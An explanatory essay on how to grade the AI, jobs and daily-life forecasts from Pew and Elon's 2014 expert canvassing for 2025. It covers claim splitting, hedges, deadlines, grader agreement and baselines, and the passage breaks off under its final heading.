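# Scoring the Forecasts Experts Made Around 2014 About AI, Jobs and Daily Life in 2025

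## What experts predicted around 2014, and how they were asked

Between 2013 and 2015, many engineers, economists, executives and futurists published forecasts of how artificial intelligence (AI) and robots would affect everyday life by 2025. Jobs got most of the attention, but some forecasters also wrote about self-driving cars, robots that look after the elderly, computers that hold conversations, and machines as lovers or friends. Now that 2025 is over, we can compare the forecasts with what happened.

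The Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan American organisation best known for opinion polls, and the Imagining the Internet Center at Elon University in North Carolina gathered the fullest collection of predictions. Aaron Smith, Janna Anderson and Lee Rainie wrote up the answers in Pew's *AI, Robotics, and the Future of Jobs*, published on 6 August 2014. The experts split almost evenly over whether machines would destroy more jobs than they created, which was the finding that made the news.

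### The Pew and Elon canvassing

Pew and Elon deliberately called their exercise a canvassing rather than a poll. They sent out invitations and counted whoever replied, without drawing a random sample that could represent a larger population. The percentages therefore describe only the people who responded.

The online form was open from 25 November 2013 to 13 January 2014. Pew and Elon invited more than 12,000 people, of whom 2,551 answered at least one of the eight questions and 1,896 (under 16% of those invited) answered the one about jobs. Most of the form had little to do with AI. Elon University's *Digital Life in 2025* (2014) brings together the other reports based on it, which cover privacy, cyber attacks, faster connections, networked household devices and threats to the open internet.

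Pew and Elon began the jobs question by stating that "self-driving cars, intelligent digital agents that can act for you, and robots" were "advancing rapidly." They then asked, "Will networked, automated, artificial intelligence (AI) applications and robotic devices have displaced more ..." Respondents answered yes or no, then explained in their own words how far they expected machines to disrupt white-collar and blue-collar work and how that would affect society.

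A bonus question asked about the rest of life: "To what degree will AI and robotics be parts of the ordinary landscape of ..." It also asked respondents to describe what would change most and what would stay much the same. Because it was not a yes-or-no question, it produced no percentage. Smith, Anderson and Rainie write that the "vast majority" expected AI and robotics to permeate daily life, but they are summarising essays and give no count.

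When experts voted on whether more jobs would be displaced than created, 48% said yes and 52% said no, a difference of fewer than a hundred people.

The vote is only a rough record of what experts expected, because respondents did not all answer the same question. The form did not define displacement, which usually means the loss of jobs or tasks to a machine or program. Elon University's *The 2014 Survey* (2014) prints many of the signed answers with each person's vote. Oscar Gandy, an emeritus professor at the University of Pennsylvania, voted yes, taking "displaced" to include people who end up in worse-paid jobs. Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, voted no, but added that he would have said yes if the word meant getting rid of dull and unpleasant work. Bob Briscoe of British Telecom voted yes while expecting "similar levels of unemployment as today." David Weinberger of Harvard's Berkman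 Center voted yes, then added, "But I don't know."

### Who the respondents were

Pew and Elon found participants through three sources. The first was a list of people they had identified as experts during five earlier rounds of the study and 12 years of research about the internet. The second was email discussion groups for people who study the internet, including those of the Association of Internet Researchers, Cybertelecom and a section of the American Sociological Association. The third was the mailing list of Pew's Internet Project, which anyone interested in technology trends might have joined.

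About 84% of respondents said they were based in North America. Asked for their "primary area of Internet interest", the largest group, 33%, chose "other". Another 19% called themselves research scientists, 10% authors, editors or journalists, and 9% entrepreneurs or business leaders. Technology developers and administrators made up 8%, advocates and activist users another 8%, and futurists and consultants 7%. Lawyers and politicians made up 2%, and "pioneers or originators" another 2%. The categories did not include AI, robotics or labour economics, so these figures don't show how many respondents had first-hand knowledge of those fields.

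Some respondents clearly had relevant expertise. David Clark worked at MIT's Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, Jim Hendler was a professor of computer science, and Varian and Michael Kende were economists. But their votes counted the same as those of a marketing consultant or a doctoral student in media studies. About half the respondents also stayed anonymous, so no one can check their credentials or track their record across forecasts.

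The 2013 invitation went to "experts and members of the interested public" alike, so "AI experts" is the wrong name for the respondents. Elon University's description of them as "Internet experts and highly engaged netizens" is about right. Pew Research Center's later *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* surveyed a more specialized group from August to October 2024. The researchers listed people who had presented or published at any of 21 AI conferences and excluded those who said their work had nothing to do with AI. Pew acknowledged that the 1,013 respondents did not represent all AI experts, but they did work on the subject.

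Pew warned in its methods section that the results covered only people who had chosen to respond, but it was less candid in its publicity. Pew Research Center's *Key Insights* (2014), a page of ready-made tweets, reported what "experts say" about jobs in 2025 and described the experts' fields as running "from computer science to marketing to social science". The Associated Press repeated the warning in *US study* (2014).

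### The arguments on each side

Those who voted no had several quite different reasons, and some of them had no great faith in the technology.

- **History.** Earlier waves of automation raised productivity without lowering total employment, and Vint Cerf of Google saw "no reason to think otherwise in this case."
- **New work.** Machines create occupations that nobody foresees, as well as jobs building and servicing the machines.
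- **Human skills.** Empathy, judgment and creativity would stay beyond the reach of computers, along with the jobs that need them.
- **Too little time.** Twelve years was too short for the technology to mature and spread; Clark doubted that autonomous devices would be "truly autonomous" by then.
- **Resistance.** Regulation, fear of liability and public hostility to job losses would slow everything down.

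The yes camp drew a different conclusion from the same history. They thought technology was already displacing workers and that this would now spread from factories to offices, where software was taking over work such as reviewing legal documents. Many expected it to happen too fast for people to retrain. They also expected the gains to go to owners and a few highly skilled workers, while everyone else would end up in badly paid service jobs. Some predicted a permanent underclass and riots.

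The two camps agreed that schools were preparing people for the wrong economy, and members of both hoped society would come to rely less on conventional jobs.

The no vote included people who expected powerful machines and plenty of new work, as well as people who expected weak machines and little change. If employment held up through 2025, both groups would have voted correctly, though at most one could have been right about AI.

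### What "AI" meant in 2013

Respondents who wrote about AI had particular products in mind. Siri, Apple's voice assistant, could set a reminder or look up the weather. IBM's question-answering system, Watson, had beaten human champions at the television quiz *Jeopardy!* in 2011. Google was testing prototype self-driving cars on public roads. Varian named Siri, Watson and Google Now, another phone assistant, as forerunners of the help people would rely on by 2025. An anonymous business school professor thought Watson was so specialised that applying it to anything else would take enormous effort.

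Several respondents noted that the meaning of "AI" shifts over time. Clark observed that people keep redefining it as whatever computers cannot yet do well. Clark's examples were speech and face recognition, which were once hard AI problems but became separate disciplines as soon as they turned into products. Bob Frankston, a computing pioneer, wrote that much of the computing of 2013 was "what we used to call AI."

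The meaning of "AI" changed again after 2022. In everyday speech it now mostly refers to large language models and the software agents that run on them. A large language model is a program that engineers train on enormous amounts of text, at first by having it predict what comes next. OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot built on such a model, in November 2022, and within a few months millions of people were using one. The same model could draft a letter, translate it, summarise a contract, write working code and keep up a conversation, tasks that would each have needed a separate system in 2013.

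Hardly anyone in the canvassing described such a thing, though a few came close. Jason Pontin, the editor of *MIT Technology Review*, wrote that progress by 2025 would depend partly on deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, which later led to language models. He called it promising but added that AI had been "a long disappointment." An anonymous software engineer expected AI to take people by surprise, because it had been oversold for so long that they had forgotten about it.

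The forecasts are hard to grade because the meaning of "AI" has changed since they were made. Someone who predicted conversation with computers may turn out to be right because of a technology they never pictured, and a respondent who dismissed "AI" may have been thinking of IBM's Watson.

### Other forecasts of the same years

A few other forecasts, made by different methods, serve as comparisons. For the World Economic Forum's *Deep Shift* (2015), more than 800 executives and experts from the technology sector estimated when 21 milestones would be reached. In 2013, Carl Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University used a statistical model to rate how readily computers could take over each American occupation. A 2014 poll asked academic economists to respond to statements about automation. The futurist Ian Pearson gave his own opinion about sex with robots. The quality of a survey depends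 on who answers it, and the quality of a model depends on the judgments that go into it, however exact its figures. A single opinion doesn't show how much informed people disagreed.

### What critics said in 2014

The harshest response came from the journalist Erik Sofge in *Popular Science* (2014), who called the Pew report an "unprecedented work of speculative fiction." He mainly targeted a prediction by Stowe Boyd, a researcher at the technology firm GigaOM, that by 2025 robotic sex partners would be commonplace and teenagers would no longer deliver pizzas. Sofge objected that technology experts who are not roboticists skip over everything between a prototype and a product, which is why robots always seem to be about ten years away.

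Sofge argued that a pizza-delivery robot would have to find its own way through an untidy world and still cost less than a teenage worker. If it flew, it would need permission that the American aviation regulator had no plans to give. The regulator's target for 2020 covered only drones under the direct control of an operator who could see them, and replacing a delivery boy with a licensed pilot saves no money. Self-driving cars would take many years to displace the existing fleet, even if a perfect one went on sale immediately, because the average car or light truck on American roads in 2013 was 11.4 years old. The equipment on each of Google's test cars cost nearly $300,000. Sofge also doubted Frey and Osborne's grasp of robotics, pointing out that some 10 million Roomba vacuum cleaners had not put house-cleaners out of work.

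This is a good argument about physical machines, but it is much weaker for software, which a company can send overnight to phones and computers that people already own. Sofge was also a little unfair to the respondents as a group, because some of them had made the same points. Jonathan Grudin of Microsoft noted that plenty of cars on the road were over ten years old and concluded that few cars would drive themselves in 2025.

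Walter Frick focused on the split itself in *Harvard Business Review*. He warned workers not to take comfort from the experts' disagreement, in an opening that Siegel (2014) reproduced for a robotics audience in *Experts have no idea if robots will steal your job*. Frick said 2,551 people answered the jobs question, but that figure is for the whole form. The headline goes further than the data allow. An even split could come from a thousand people who are certain of yes and a thousand who are certain of no, or from two thousand who are guessing. Pew and Elon did not ask for probabilities, so we can't tell from their figures how confident the experts were.

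Technology writer Doug Hill (2014) complained in *A critical review of Pew's survey on automation and jobs* that some respondents showed no real expertise and that some answers made little sense. He judged the smartest comment to be one by John Markoff of the *New York Times*, who had objected that the form left out the answer he believed in, "too hard to predict." Pew printed Markoff's reply among the arguments that technology creates new jobs, although Markoff also expected "a vast displacement of labor."

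### Capability, adoption and effect

Much of what Sofge disliked comes from mixing three kinds of claim. A capability claim is about what a machine can do, such as "a car can drive itself across a city." An adoption claim is about how widely people use it, such as "one car in ten drives itself." An effect claim is about what that use does to people or the economy, such as "taxi drivers are out of work."

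The better answers in the canvassing treated these separately. William Schrader, who co-founded the early internet provider PSINet, could not see why anyone would employ a truck driver if self-driving vehicles worked flawlessly and cheaply in 2025. He still voted no, because he thought society would not let such vehicles drive freely by then, partly for fear of job losses. Henning Schulzrinne, a computer scientist at Columbia University, separated adoption from effect. He thought trucks might well drive themselves on motorways, but somebody would still have to unload them.

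Boyd combined several predictions into one, from autonomous vehicles in widespread use to "the immediate end of taxi drivers and truck drivers." Suppose, for illustration, that a forecaster gives an 80% chance that the vehicles work, a 50% chance that they spread widely if they work, and a 50% chance that drivers lose their jobs if they spread. The chance that all three happen is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 20%, even though each step has at least a 50% chance.

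Pew and Elon's jobs question was about a net effect on jobs, and their "ordinary landscape" question was mainly about adoption. Neither was directly about what machines would be able to do, so predictions about capability have to come from the written answers, such as the anonymous software engineer's prediction that AI would pass adult reading comprehension tests by 2020.

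## Turning written opinions into claims that can be checked

The written answers contain hundreds of predictions, but we can mark very few of them right or wrong as they stand. People were typing comments into an online form, not placing bets, so they wrote "common" or "widespread" without saying how common, or where. Somebody has to turn each comment into precise statements before grading it, and a grader who does this carelessly can make almost any forecaster look wise or foolish. The safest order of work is this:

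1. Gather all the answers, including the ones nobody quoted.
2. Fix a rule for choosing which answers to grade.
3. Split any answer that contains several predictions.
4. Give each claim a subject, a threshold and a date.
5. Record the author's hedges.
6. Write the resolution rule, which sets out what evidence would make the claim right or wrong.
7. Only then look at what happened.

The grader looks up the outcome last because a grader who knows it will be tempted to pick whichever threshold gives the expected answer. Anyone grading these forecasts now already has a rough idea of the outcomes, such as how common self-driving taxis were in 2025. The best remedy is to base each threshold on the forecaster's own words and on comparisons from 2013. Where two thresholds are equally reasonable, the grader should publish both grades.

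### Gathering the answers

The answers to the jobs question filled 250 single-spaced pages, according to Elon University. Pew's report quotes a small part of them, and the quotations are not a fair sample. They were chosen to illustrate themes, and the report has a separate section for "out of the box" responses. Vivid answers also attract more attention afterwards. For example, Sofge wrote about Boyd's prediction of robotic sex partners but not about the answer from Jari Arkko of Ericsson, who expected no significant change in 12 years.

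Elon University posted the anonymous answers on one web page and most of the signed ones on another, so a grader who combines the two can read far more answers than Pew quotes. Some answers then appear twice. Pew quotes an unnamed former chair of an internet standards group who expected change to be "pretty gradual", and the same words appear on Elon's page under Jim McQuaid's name. The wording can also differ. In Pew's version of an answer by Glenn Edens, of the research company PARC, it is "likely" that most consumer services will move towards self-service. In Elon's version, "likely" is in the previous sentence, and the prediction about self-service has no hedge. Elon's text is longer and presumably closer to what Edens typed.

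Reading every answer is a lot of work, but it is feasible. Pew Research Center (2006) explains that before the canvassings began, researchers had logged and categorised more than 4,200 predictions that 1,000 people made in the early 1990s. A language model could now do the first pass. A grader with less time can number the answers and draw 200 at random, or take every answer that mentions cars. Either rule will do if the grader chooses it beforehand.

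Answers that make no prediction should stay in the count, so that readers can see how many of the 1,896 answers can't be right or wrong about 2025. For example, David Bollier, a writer on the commons, only recommended an economist's work, and Craig Newmark, the founder of Craigslist, wrote only that "People can do things that systems can't."

### The clairvoyance test

A claim passes what forecasters call the clairvoyance test if someone who knew every fact about the world on 31 December 2025, including every sale, car journey and medical record, could tell whether it came true without asking what its author meant. A claim that fails the test needs more work.

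A few respondents made predictions that came close to passing the clairvoyant test without rewording. Fred Hapgood, a science writer, predicted that a human would still wait on you in "even a medium-quality restaurant" in 2025. To judge this, the clairvoyant would need to know little more than which country Hapgood had in mind and whether a few robot waiters would make the claim false. Linda Neuhauser, a professor of public health at Berkeley, predicted that by 2020 half of Americans would have access to mobile phone applications with AI components. Her prediction has a subject, a threshold and a date, but it was also very safe, because Siri had been on iPhones since 2011.

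A forecast that includes a number can still be hard to check. Mike Roberts, an internet pioneer, had "no doubt whatever" that in 2025 "human electronic avatars" would do 10–20% of what people did in 2013. That percentage could refer to hours, tasks or wages, and each could give a different answer. Boyd wrote that robots "could impact up to 50% of jobs". No outcome could contradict this claim, because "could" allows for nothing happening and "up to" allows for any figure below 50.

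### Splitting Stowe Boyd's answer

Boyd's answer about daily life is a few sentences long but contains at least seven predictions. Boyd didn't name a country, but the rest of the answer mentions that truck driving is the most common job for American men, so it is reasonable to check the predictions for the United States.

| Topic | What Boyd predicted | A version we could check, as of 31 December 2025 |
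|---|---|---|
| Pizza | Teenagers hoping for a tip will not deliver it | Machines make more than half of American pizza deliveries |
| Farm work | Robotic vehicles will raise food | Driverless machines do more than half the fieldwork on American farms |
| City farms | Small urban plots will become "the norm" | None: it is unclear what they would be the norm for |
| X-rays: the machine's part | Several AI systems will review them | AI software examines more than half of American X-rays |
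| X-rays: the human's part | People will look only when the machines disagree | More than half of American X-rays get a final report without a person looking at them |
| Sex robots: use | They will be "a commonplace" | Depends on the threshold |
| Sex robots: reaction | They will cause "scorn and division" | A national survey finds at least a quarter of adults for them and a quarter against |

The threshold of "more than half" is a judgement. Taken literally, Boyd's pizza prediction would fail if one teenager delivered one pizza, which is plainly not what he meant. It could also come true without any robots, if delivery apps replaced all the teenagers with adults in their own cars. The prediction comes from an answer about robots, so the checkable version has to mention machines.

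The two X-ray claims need separate grades because software could examine every X-ray in the country while a radiologist still looked at each one. The first claim would then be right and the second wrong. A single grade for both would have to be "partly right", and a reader could not tell which claim was right.

Splitting answers into separate claims gives more weight to people who wrote more. Boyd supplies seven claims here and several more about drivers and car ownership, while Newmark supplies none. To compare people, a grader should first average the scores for each person's claims, so that one long answer doesn't count ten times as much as a short one.

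### Two thresholds for "commonplace"

The claim about sex robots depends on the word "commonplace", which has at least two defensible readings.

Under a usage test, sex robots are commonplace if at least 10% of American adults have used one in the past year. Boyd compared the scorn for sex robots to critics' complaints about selfies in 2013, which supports this reading because selfies were commonplace in the sense that huge numbers of ordinary people took them.

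On a test of presence, sex robots are commonplace if several companies sell them openly and most adults know they exist. This is also a normal use of the word. Private jets, for example, are a familiar part of modern life, though hardly anyone flies in one. The test fits the second half of Boyd's sentence too, because people can quarrel about a product that few of them own.

Suppose that by the end of 2025, 1% of adults had used a sex robot, several companies sold them and 70% of adults knew about them. Boyd would be wrong on the test of use and right on the test of presence, even though the facts are the same. The test of use seems closer to what Boyd meant, because he compared sex robots to selfies, but the grader should report both results, since the choice of test matters only if the grades differ.

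A threshold that fits one person's use of "commonplace" may not fit another's. Barry Chudakov, a consultant, predicted that robots and furry AI companions in hospitals and elder care facilities would be "as commonplace as Band-Aids". Every hospital has sticking plasters, so his prediction requires a far higher rate of adoption than Boyd's, though in a much narrower setting.

The subject of the claim also needs a fixed definition. A robotic sex partner has a body that moves, so chatbots don't count toward Boyd's claim, however many people fall in love with them.

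### Hedges are part of the claim

Boyd wrote "will" throughout the passage on daily life. Doc Searls, who ran a project on customers' control of their data at Harvard's Berkman Center, was much more careful. Searls called fitting self-driving cars into a century of driving habits and several layers of regulation "a tall order", and wrote that "if it happens, 2025 is probably too early a date for seeing lots of ...", except perhaps "in a few isolated geographies".

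A fair version of Searls's forecast would be that self-driving cars make up less than 1% of the cars on American roads at the end of 2025, and that any places where they are numerous are few. The word "perhaps" in the original means that Searls allowed for such places without predicting them, so their absence wouldn't count against the forecast. Shortening the forecast to "there will be no self-driving cars in 2025" would be unfair, because a single driverless taxi service in Phoenix would then prove Searls wrong, even though the original allows for one.

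The exception also needs a limit, or it could cover so many places that the claim would mean little. Forty American cities with numerous self-driving cars would not be "a few isolated geographies". Ten metropolitan areas might be a generous maximum. Both numbers are a grader's invention, but they allow for Searls's hedge without extending it.

That leaves "probably", which indicates how confident Searls was. We can't judge this from the yes or no in front of each answer, because some respondents voted yes while unsure. Bob Ubell of New York University voted yes but said "not sure" would have been more accurate, and Rui Correia of Netday Namibia voted yes but asked for a "maybe". We therefore have to judge confidence from the wording, which people interpret very differently.

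The classic example is a March 1951 estimate in which the CIA's Office of National Estimates called a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia that year a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, a Yale historian who helped to run the office, took this to mean a chance of about 65%. His colleagues on the Board of National Estimates had been using the same phrase, but when Kent asked what probability they meant, their figures ranged from 20% to 80%, according to an account quoted in *How likely is “likely”?* (Collins, 2018).

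Kent (1964), in *Words of Estimative Probability*, argued for using a few such expressions consistently. Kent also wanted to attach numbers to them, but according to the CIA's introduction to the essay, that effort "did not prevail". The essay opens with an officer briefing colleagues about a photograph. The officer reports a new airfield with a 10,000-foot runway, says it is "almost certainly" military, and adds that it is "possible" the country will make it part of its system of strategic bases. The first statement is a fact, the second a judgement about the present, and the third a guess about the future. The Pew respondents also mixed these kinds of statement. Searls's answer includes the number of Americans who died in car crashes and the observation that prototypes already existed. Neither is a forecast, so neither belongs on the list of claims.

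David Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* reports a survey in which people broadly agreed about what "probable" and a few equivalents meant but disagreed a good deal about other expressions. Searls's "probably" is therefore easier to interpret than "may well", which Elizabeth Albrycht, a marketing lecturer in Paris, used when predicting that people would stop noticing AI and robots by 2025. Vint Cerf called self-driving cars "very likely by 2025". The probability is fairly clear, but he could have meant that one would exist, that shops would sell them or that most people would use them.

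Plain "will" poses a different problem, because it might express certainty or just be how English speakers talk about the future. Kesselman (2008), in *Verbal probability expressions in national intelligence estimates*, studied 50 words expressing probability in the main judgements of American intelligence estimates from the 1950s to the 2000s. "Will" was by far the most common, with more than 700 occurrences. Treating each of Boyd's uses of "will" as a 100% forecast would penalise a writing style, so recording "no hedge" is safer.

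A range of probabilities represents a hedged claim more honestly than a single figure. A grader might take "probably" to mean 60% to 85% and "may well" to mean 35% to 75%, then check whether the conclusions change within those ranges. If they do, the conclusions depend on how the grader interprets those words.

### Why "by 2025" needs a fixed deadline

"By 2025" can mean before the year begins or before it ends, and Pew and Elon didn't specify which. Among the respondents, David Clark and Jari Arkko counted 12 years, William Schrader 11, and Marc Rotenberg, a privacy campaigner, 10. This makes a big difference for AI forecasts because, counting from December 2013, 10 years ended in December 2023, when ChatGPT was barely a year old, and 12 years ended in December 2025.

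The deadline of 31 December 2025 is the latest sensible reading of "2025", so it gives people who predicted change as much time as they could reasonably ask for. It is harder on sceptics such as Rotenberg, who thought wide use of self-driving cars was unlikely within 10 years but is graded over 12. If a sceptic's grade depends on those extra two years, the grader should say so. Forecasts that named their own date should be graded at that date, which is 2020 for Neuhauser's claim about phones.

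Evidence published after the deadline can be used if it describes conditions before the deadline. In February 2026, 5% of American adults told Pew Research Center (2026) that they had ridden in a driverless car. The share can hardly have been higher in December 2025, so 5% is a rough upper limit for the deadline. A taxi service that opened in March 2026 can't be used to score a forecast for 2025, because it opened after the deadline.

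Unless a forecast's date is treated as firm, people tend to call a failed forecast early rather than wrong. A columnist at MediaPost, a trade publication for advertisers, looked back at a 2005 forecast, also published by Elon, that "autopilot" vehicles would be common by 2015, and judged it "Not quite there yet, but close." That judgment would be hard to disprove if the date is treated loosely, because the forecast set no threshold for "common."

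### What Elon's 2020 review measured

In *Predicting the Internet* (Vogels, Rainie and Anderson, 2020), Pew and Elon revisited four of their canvassings from 2005 to 2011, which had asked experts about life in 2020. In Elon University's press release, *Digital Life 2020* (2020), Rainie said most of the experts' predictions had been "striking in their accuracy".

The review can't support Rainie's remark. The four canvassings put 33 scenarios to respondents. The authors chose eight topics, covering nine of those scenarios, without explaining how they chose. They set no thresholds and calculated no score. Their findings, which Elon University's *2005-2011 Predictions for Digital Life 2020* (2020) gives in full, are also much less flattering than the remark.

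| Scenario for 2020 | Majority view | What the authors found |
|---|---|---|
| The internet enhances human intelligence | 81% agreed | No clear verdict |
| The internet makes people more tolerant | 56% disagreed | Mostly signs of polarisation |
| Technology firms have to protect citizens from their governments | 51% chose this | It did not happen |
| English displaces some other languages | 57% disagreed | The majority was "somewhat accurate", with large caveats |
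| Virtual reality makes most people more productive and many addicted | 56% agreed | It had not quite happened |
| Augmented reality and virtual worlds become part of daily life | 55% agreed | It had not happened yet |
| Work and private time merge, to people's benefit | 56% agreed | "Indisputably true" |
| Anyone anywhere can get very cheap mobile service | 56% agreed | 93% had 3G coverage or better, but prices varied enormously |
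| Institutions become much more efficient and responsive | 72% agreed | Mixed evidence |

By this account, the majority was clearly right once, roughly right about tolerance and languages, wrong three times, and neither right nor wrong on the other three. Even the vote on intelligence is uncertain, because Pew Research Center's original report put agreement at 76% of 895 respondents, not 81%. The higher figure may cover only some of those respondents.

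The one scenario rated "indisputably true" combined several claims that should have been checked separately. It said that office workers in rich countries would have "willingly eliminated" the boundary between work and personal time, and that this would be good for them. The authors' main evidence is that COVID-19 sent Americans home to work. That supports the claim that the boundary blurred, but it is weak evidence that workers chose this willingly, and the authors didn't check whether workers were better off.

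They also interviewed nine former respondents and introduced several as people who had seen the future correctly. Finding a few such people tells us very little about the rest, because the pool was large. The 2008 canvassing alone had 1,196 participants (Pew Internet, 2008). If each had only a one-in-twenty chance of being right about something surprising, about 60 would have been right, far more than the nine interviewed.

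The authors also did not always check what the interviewees had said. They wrote that Louis Nauges, a technology strategist, had anticipated the implications of mobile internet well. Nauges had predicted that mobile access would dominate, but also that by 2020 most mobile networks would offer at least one gigabit per second "anywhere, anytime". The authors' own figures show that 85% of the world's population had 4G coverage in 2020, and ordinary 4G connections were many times slower than a gigabit. Boyd, another of the nine, was praised for predicting a fragmented web, and told the interviewers that thinking about the future was "more like science fiction than drawing a flowchart".

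The review can reasonably be defended, since it was meant to reflect on old forecasts, not to measure a success rate, and it included a warning that the canvassings represented only the people who took part. It included failures along with successes. Both sides of the argument about intelligence were interviewed, and one of the nine, the futurist Jamais Cascio, admitted to having "entirely missed" the internet's effect on emotion. Some of the successes were also impressive. Christine Boese, a digital strategist, saw in 2008 that the internet was pushing people to extremes, when many hoped for the opposite. Rainie, who had helped to run the canvassings for years, may well have had many more such answers in mind, but without a count of the failures nobody can tell how unusual these successes were.

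## Grading the claims and calculating scores

Once a claim has a resolution rule, the grader looks up what happened and awards points. A claim earns two points if it came true by the deadline, one if it came partly true, and none if it failed. The grader cannot score some claims because their wording is too loose or nobody measured the outcome. These claims earn no points but stay in the published list.

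"Partly right" is the hardest grade to assign, because almost any failed prediction resembles something that did happen. The grader should therefore decide beforehand what a prediction must get right to earn one point. For example, Boyd predicted that people would look at X-rays only when the machines disagreed. If full marks require that more than half of American X-rays get a final report without a person looking at them, one point might require a quarter. A boom in sales of X-ray software would earn no points, because Boyd didn't predict one.

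### Arb's study of three science fiction writers

Arb Research, a small consultancy, used the same three grades in 2022 to mark more than 450 predictions by Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Holden Karnofsky commissioned the study and explains why in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*. Karnofsky, who helped run the foundation Open Philanthropy at the time, had argued that advanced AI could make this the most important century in history. A common reply was that people are hopeless at predicting the distant future. He wanted to test that claim on writers who had thought a lot about technology but were famous for their stories rather than their accuracy.

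Arb collected 475 files, covering about a third of the three writers' non-fiction, and ignored their fiction. The team searched the files with software and by eye, and dropped any prediction unrelated to technology. They noted whether each remaining prediction was about technology alone or about its effect on the economy or culture. Most had no date, so Arb generally used the average time horizon of the same writer's dated predictions. Arb therefore set many of the deadlines itself. Arb and its contractors then graded each prediction as unambiguously right, unambiguously wrong, or "ambiguous or near miss".

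The table gives the results for predictions that looked at least 30 years ahead.

| Writer | Right | Ambiguous or near miss | Wrong | Share right, ignoring the middle grade | Share right, out of all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 14 | 29 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 48 | 148 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 7 | 41 | 32% | 28% |

Karnofsky quotes the higher percentages, which exclude predictions given the middle grade. Asimov's score falls by nine percentage points if his 14 predictions with that grade count as misses.

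Arb also rated the difficulty of each prediction from 1 to 5. A 1 was already generally known, a 2 was something experts agreed on, a 3 was speculative but in line with a trend, a 4 went beyond the trend or was unusually detailed, and a 5 had no trend behind it. On predictions rated 4 or 5, again leaving out those with the middle grade for accuracy, Clarke was right on 14 out of 24, Asimov on 10 out of 21, and Heinlein on 1 out of 17, and nearly all of Heinlein's correct predictions were easy ones.

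These ratings are useful but uncertain, because a grader in 2022 has to guess what seemed surprising in 1964, and things that came true tend to look obvious afterwards. One of Clarke's predictions, about satellites that would let people contact each other anywhere on Earth, was rated difficult when Karnofsky began writing, but Arb then lowered it to a 3, and Karnofsky disagreed. The samples are also small. Asimov's best figure, 83% for difficult, dated predictions about technology alone, is based on five right and one wrong, and leaves out another four in the middle grade.

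The study took about eight weeks. To find mistakes, Arb offered readers $5 for every spreadsheet cell they persuaded the team to change.

### How strict to be

The programmer Dan Luu thinks Arb and Karnofsky were much too generous. Luu graded a different set of futurists, from a Wikipedia list, taking each prediction as written. Ray Kurzweil, who had claimed 86% accuracy, got 4 out of 59, or 7%. The physicist Michio Kaku got 3%.

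Luu mainly objects that a near miss is still a miss, so Karnofsky should not have dropped near misses from the total. Luu also found that Arb had given full marks to statements that could hardly be wrong. One was that computers' ability to foster creativity "may well be utilized to its fullest", and another was only a string of questions about computers in sport. Other predictions marked "right" were that some existing trend would become a bit more important. Karnofsky had used the success rate to defend precise forecasts, but Luu adds that a success rate on predictions this vague is little evidence of how precise ones will do.

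The middle grade is still worth keeping. Someone who predicted in 1960 that a thing would exist by 2010, and saw it arrive in 2011, knew a lot more than someone who predicted it for 1965, and giving both zero would hide that difference. Arb's mistake was to put near misses and ambiguous cases in one category, because we can learn something about the forecaster from a near miss but only about the wording from an ambiguous case.

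Luu's rule against grading predictions that admit uncertainty, such as those that say "may well", is also a bit hard on cautious forecasters. They get no credit for caution, even though Luu criticises futurists for being too certain. Luu is right that such predictions can't be marked true or false, but a grader can still give them rough probabilities, as with Searls's "probably", and score them separately.

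Luu graded nine predictions that the software engineer Steve Yegge made in 2004 and gave them 4.5 out of 9 as written, or between 7 and 8 if Yegge got credit for being right about the direction. The half point suggests that even Luu finds it hard to avoid a middle grade. Because leniency can move a score from 50% to over 80%, a percentage means very little unless the grader also publishes the rule and the individual grades.

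### Two graders

A single grader can be consistently wrong without noticing, so two people usually grade the same claims using the same resolution rules. Neither sees the other's grades until both have finished, and if possible neither sees the forecasters' names. They then compare grades, and a third person settles any disagreements they can't resolve.

Disagreements about grades are usually about what a prediction means. Heinlein predicted that a "giant radar net" run by an electronic brain would control all aircraft across a continent. Arb at first marked this right, apparently because autopilots exist. A reader objected that Heinlein meant central control by computer, and Arb moved it to the middle grade, though the reader would have marked it wrong. Neither disputed how aircraft fly, so a clear resolution rule would have prevented most of the argument.

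Simple percentage agreement exaggerates how well two graders agree, because they will often agree by luck when most claims get the same grade. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Suppose two people grade 100 claims, and each marks 70 wrong, 20 partly right and 10 right. If they had assigned those grades at random, they would have agreed on about 0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1², or 54%, of the claims. If they actually agree on 80%, kappa is (0.80 − 0.54) ÷ (1 − 0.54), or about 0.57. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance, so 0.57 is respectable, but the graders still have 20 disagreements to discuss. Weighted kappa suits this scale because it penalises a disagreement between "right" and "wrong" more than one between neighbouring grades.

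When several people grade the same prediction, someone also has to decide how to combine their grades. In 2020 Stuart Armstrong had volunteers rate 105 of Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 from 1 (true) to 5 (false). Luu points out that only three predictions had an average closer to "true" than to "weakly true". If we use the most common grade for each prediction, about 14 come out true. A few harsh raters can move a prediction's average toward "false" without changing its most common grade, so it makes sense to choose the method before seeing the grades.

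### Baselines

Even a fair grade doesn't show whether a forecaster was any good. Luu notes that the economist Bryan Caplan reports winning 23 bets out of 23, mostly by betting against people who made wild claims. That takes judgement, but someone who forecasts this way will never predict a big change until it is nearly certain. Kurzweil's few successes were similar. For example, he predicted that cochlear implants would be in widespread use by 2019, but their use had already been growing steadily for years.

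An expert's score can be compared with the score of a baseline, a simple rule for making predictions. The simplest baseline always predicts that nothing will change, and a slightly more sophisticated one extends the current trend in a straight line. Both are graded on the same claims as the expert, under the same rules. Hapgood's prediction that a human would still wait on you in a restaurant matches the no-change baseline, so Hapgood can't outscore it on this claim, whatever happened. Boyd's prediction about sex robots is the opposite of the no-change prediction, so one of the two must score lower. If the no-change baseline earns 30 points out of 40, an expert's 24 is worse than predicting no change, even though it looks fairly good on its own.

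Baselines partly serve the same purpose as Arb's difficulty ratings but require less guessing, because a grader can calculate the trend from figures published before the forecast instead of imagining how surprising the prediction felt.

### Jim Carroll grades himself

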